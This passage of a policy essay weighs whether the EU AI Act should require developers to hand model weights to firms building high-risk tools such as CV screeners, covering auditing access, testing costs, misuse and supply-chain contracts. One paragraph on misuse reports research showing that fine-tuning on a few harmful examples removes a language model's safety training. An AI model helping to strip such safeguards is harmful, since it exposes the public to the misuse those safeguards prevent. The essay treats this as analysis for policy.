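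The idea of model transfer is harder to trace to another source. Neither Tudorache's amendment nor Voss's included it, and Parliament's passage closely follows the report's advice. The passage combines the report's two remedies by calling for continuing cooperation "unless" the model is transferred with documentation.

This structure also suggests that Parliament drew on the report rather than on Engler's November 2022 article. The article left out cooperation and called for compulsory transfer, which Parliament never proposed. Only Parliament's hope that a firm holding the model could "fully comply" by itself resembles the article, where Engler claimed that such a firm could "fully bear responsibility". But the report had already raised the concern that firms using APIs might be unable to meet all the Act's requirements, so Parliament could have reached that wording without reading the article.

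## Objections and later evidence on model transfer

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Engler's article, but others working on the same problem had reached different conclusions. Researchers have since examined his claim that a firm cannot properly evaluate a model through an API.

### Other answers to the same problem

Six weeks before Engler's article appeared, ten industry associations urged the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act. In a joint statement led by the software trade group BSA (2022), they warned that the proposed duties would place "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI" and harm open-source development. Engler made similar complaints about the Council's plan. But excluding general-purpose AI would have made the CV firm responsible, as under the Commission's draft, for a tool whose main component it could not inspect. The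 associations' objection about low-risk AI also does not apply to Engler's rule, which covers only high-risk uses.

In *How the EU can take on the challenge posed by general-purpose AI systems*, the Mozilla Foundation (2022) wanted the original developer and the company adapting its model to share responsibility. In its example, a company fine-tunes another firm's language model through an API to summarise job applicants' writing samples. The company cannot document the data used to build the original model. The developer cannot test the fine-tuned model properly because it does not know how the company uses it and cannot see the fine-tuning data. Mozilla wanted each firm to meet the requirements it could, and the developer to carry out its own conformity assessment.

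Engler wanted to move the model to the responsible firm, whereas Mozilla preferred to give each responsibility to the firm that already had the necessary information. Mozilla's approach works better for training data, which only the developer can check. It is less helpful to a firm trying to find out why its CV-screening tool gives parents lower scores, because the firm would still see only the model's outputs.

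In *The value chain of general-purpose AI* (2023), Küspert, Moës and Dunlop argued that requirements for design, quality and reliability should be the same however a developer releases its model, because different rules would distort the market. Engler's rule would create such a difference by closing one sales channel for high-risk uses. However, they listed the sale of model weights among the business models that developers might adopt.

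Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, took the view furthest from Engler's. He pointed out that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use without having a copy. He wanted developers to keep their models on their own servers and control who used them and for what. He thought researchers could still examine a model closely by sending the developer a program that analyses its inner workings, which the developer could run before returning the results. If that works, a firm might be able to get the tests Engler wanted without receiving the model file.

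### What a firm can test without the file

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues agreed with Engler about the limits of ordinary APIs. They surveyed research on testing methods and sorted the methods by the access each requires, but did not run an experiment.

An auditor with "black-box" access can only send inputs and read outputs. An auditor with "white-box" access has the weights and can see all the model's internal calculations. Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate level, "de facto white-box" access, where the auditor can run any analysis on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. The table adapts their classification to the CV firm.

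| Method | Ordinary API | Remote access to the model's internals | Model file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing scores for paired CVs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reading the probability of each possible score | If the developer reveals it | Yes | Yes |
| Calculating which changes to a CV would most affect its score | No | Yes | Yes |
| Studying the model's internal activity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
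| Checking the original training data | No | No | No |
| Copying the weights | No | No | Yes |

Some of the weaknesses that Casper and colleagues found in black-box testing apply to hiring. A model can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even if its reasoning is biased. If the CV firm asks the model to explain a low score, the explanation may not match how the model arrived at it. Testers also tend to find only the failures they think to look for, whereas someone with the weights can calculate which inputs are most likely to make the model fail.

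Internal activity can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. In one of their examples, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to suit its users' politics. If a second program cannot predict from the chatbot's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, the chatbot is probably not doing so. The CV firm could look for traces of parental leave in the same way, but this test would seldom rule out the fault, because a model that has just processed the words "parental leave" will almost certainly have traces of them in its internal activity.

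The table supports Engler's claim that an ordinary API is too restrictive, but not his conclusion that the model has to move. If the developer allowed it, a firm could remotely run every test that it could run with its own copy of the model.

In 2024 researchers were still working out how to design an API for remote access that was flexible enough but didn't expose internal values that would let a user reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues suggested that auditors could instead work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. But a developer is unlikely to offer thousands of customers the same access, so the CV firm would probably have to rely on an auditor's findings.

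*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) views black-box testing more favourably. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but also as well suited to AI, because an auditor can easily query a system repeatedly and see how it would behave in practice. Such testing is very useful in hiring, because a low score harms an applicant whatever caused it, and the CV firm can measure differences in scores through an API. The firm needs the model's internals mainly to find, explain and repair rare failures.

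The most relevant recent paper, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), provides a compliance checklist for a tool much like the CV firm's, which uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and produce a shortlist. The checklist turns the Act's requirements into questions and gives examples of the evidence a firm could use to answer them. Several of the researchers work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

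Much of that evidence is available with a closed model. A firm can invent applicants with different backgrounds, remove items from a CV to see how the score changes, and set alerts for when different groups' scores diverge. With an open model, it can also calculate which parts of a CV influenced the score most and document intermediate scoring steps. Punzi and colleagues also list benchmark results as evidence from open models, but a firm could get those through an API. Punzi and colleagues have not yet evaluated the checklist in a working recruitment system, so it is unclear how much the extra evidence would improve a conformity assessment.

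Punzi and colleagues were more concerned about documentation. The Act requires developers to prepare a detailed account of their training methods and main design choices for regulators, but firms such as the CV firm are entitled only to a shorter version. Punzi and colleagues thought the fuller account would help these firms comply, and looked to contracts for the missing details.

Having the file also lets a firm decide when the model changes, an advantage that their checklist points to and that has little to do with testing methods. A developer may update a model behind an API and change how it scores CVs, so a test from March may be a poor guide to how the tool scores them in June.

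### The cost of testing

Engler also objected that charging by volume discourages routine testing. Suppose the CV firm takes 10,000 CVs, puts 20 names on each to look for bias by sex or ethnicity, and tries 5 versions of its instructions. That makes 1 million calls to the model. If each call uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments developers charge for), the test uses 1 billion tokens.

In late 2022 OpenAI charged $0.02 per 1,000 tokens for its largest GPT-3 model, so the test would have cost $20,000. Repeating it after each of 20 changes to the tool would have cost $400,000. Engler was right that such prices would deter a small company.

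This test costs $1,000 for every dollar charged per million tokens, and prices soon fell a long way. In July 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a more capable model than GPT-3, at 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. If 950 of the 1,000 tokens in each call are input, the test costs about $173, and 20 repetitions cost about $3,450.

More capable models cost more, and a model that reasons at length before scoring each CV can use several times as many tokens. At $10 per million tokens, the original test would still cost $10,000. But the firm could start with 1,000 CVs for $1,000, and it would also have to pay for computing if it ran its own copy of the model. Price is therefore no longer a strong reason to require model transfer.

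Limits on the number of requests may now be a bigger obstacle. Shevlane recommended them partly to stop customers from training a rival model on the replies. Lawmakers could require developers to raise the limits for customers testing a high-risk product, which is close to the "middle-ground approach" Engler suggested in 2023.

### Misuse and theft

Engler had conceded that his proposal would probably make misuse "mildly worse". Shevlane's argument suggests that Engler underestimated the problem. A developer that hosts its model can monitor how people use it, block those who break the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. It loses these controls over any copy it hands over, and the recipient may pass the copy on.

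Holding back part of the software offers little protection. Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot without the code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive, but Shevlane noted that users could find substitute code online.

Engler's proposal would let developers lease their models, and a lease could come with technical locks, two of which Shevlane described. A developer can encrypt the weights so that the model works properly only with a secret key, or make the model so sensitive that any change to its weights ruins its performance. But both locks make the model hard to retrain, and the second would also prevent pruning, so the CV firm would lose much of what it was supposed to gain from having the file.

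The objection is stronger now than it was in 2022, when Engler's examples of misuse were deepfakes, harassment and disinformation. Leading models can now help with cyberattacks and dangerous biological work, and the safeguards against this depend partly on the developer hosting the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a less reliable safeguard once somebody else has the weights. Casper and colleagues cited several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a language model's safety measures.

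Theft is a concern even if every customer is honest. Engler's rule would put copies of a model on the servers of firms that make software for hiring, education, medicine and finance, and many of these firms would have weaker security than the developer. The description "mildly worse" is hard to defend for the most capable models. It is more reasonable for smaller models, which may be all a firm needs to screen CVs.

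Engler's wording allowed developers to forbid high-risk uses instead of handing over the weights. Developers of the most capable models would probably do this, which would limit the danger.

### Models that firms can already download

Firms can now download many capable models. The best of them trails the best closed model by a few per cent on the Arena leaderboard, according to the Stanford report that CEPS cited in 2026. The CV firm could download such a model and run every test Engler described.

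A gap that small probably matters little for scoring CVs. Punzi and colleagues nevertheless focused on closed models because they thought this reflected what companies do. They cited research from 2024 in which closed models performed better and seemed more reliable, as well as market pressure to adopt the latest technology.

A downloaded model may come without the documentation Engler wanted, and the firm using it may have no one to contact when it finds a fault. The firm also needs enough computing power, which Küspert and colleagues described as expensive and scarce.

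The case for requiring model transfer is weaker when any firm that wants to hold its own model can do so. But open models don't help people who apply through a tool whose maker chose an API for convenience and never looked closely at the model. Engler's rule would have forced that company to change.

### Passing information along the chain

The Act relies instead on written agreements between the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers, under Article 25(4). *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) examines what these agreements should contain. Schnurr wrote it for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave the series "support and/or input", though the paper states that they are not responsible for its contents.

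Schnurr thinks a supplier must at least provide any information the firm needs to comply and cannot reasonably find out for itself. For the CV firm, this might include the risks the developer has identified, gaps in its training data, the results of its bias tests, and the conditions in which the model performs badly. He offered these categories as a starting point for discussion.

He also wanted developers to tell firms about serious incidents in other products that use the same model. This would help with faults that appear only after a tool is on sale. CERRE (2025) had pointed out that the Act does not specifically require developers to share this information with downstream firms unless their models pose systemic risk.

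Schnurr did not propose giving customers the weights. He grouped them with source code and internal documentation as sensitive assets, because the Act protects suppliers' intellectual property and trade secrets. He suggested that suppliers publish general information, share more sensitive details under confidentiality agreements, and show the most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted third party. He acknowledged that Article 25(4) does not currently provide a separate legal basis for this last option.

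Agreements become harder to reach as the chain gets longer. The CV firm might build its tool on one company's general assistant, which runs on another company's model, as Microsoft's Copilot runs on OpenAI's models. It would then have a contract with the assistant's seller but perhaps none with the model's developer.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy, make this problem worse. An agent that assesses job applications might combine several models and consult a search engine. The CV firm cannot sign an agreement with a supplier it cannot identify, and the search company may not know that its service is part of a hiring tool. Engler's proposal has the same difficulty, because the assistant's seller may not have the weights to hand over, and a copy of a model does not include the live search engine the agent relies on.

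Schnurr proposed passing information along the chain one link at a time. The CV firm would make an agreement with the assistant's seller, which would get what it needed from the model's developer. This is more practical than asking a small firm to track down every supplier, but information could be lost at each step. Schnurr admitted that Article 25(4) contains little on duties further up the chain and asked for guidance on them.

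He would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and let them rule out high-risk uses in their terms. Those terms would not protect a supplier that had such a contract and knowingly accepted the use. That exception would prevent the most obvious evasion, but the overall limit favours large suppliers, including some of CERRE's members. Schnurr recognised that unequal bargaining power might prevent firms from reaching adequate agreements, and thought voluntary contracts might not be enough.

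Firms have more time to negotiate than lawmakers planned. The duties for hiring tools and other listed high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but that year lawmakers postponed them to December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products apply from August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the whole Act takes effect.

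According to CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the AI Office was still developing guidelines on these questions in June. Punzi and colleagues reported in November that the AI Office had not published its voluntary model contract terms either. Meanwhile, the CV firm can adapt sample clauses from the Society for Computers and Law or from a Commission-supported group of public buyers.
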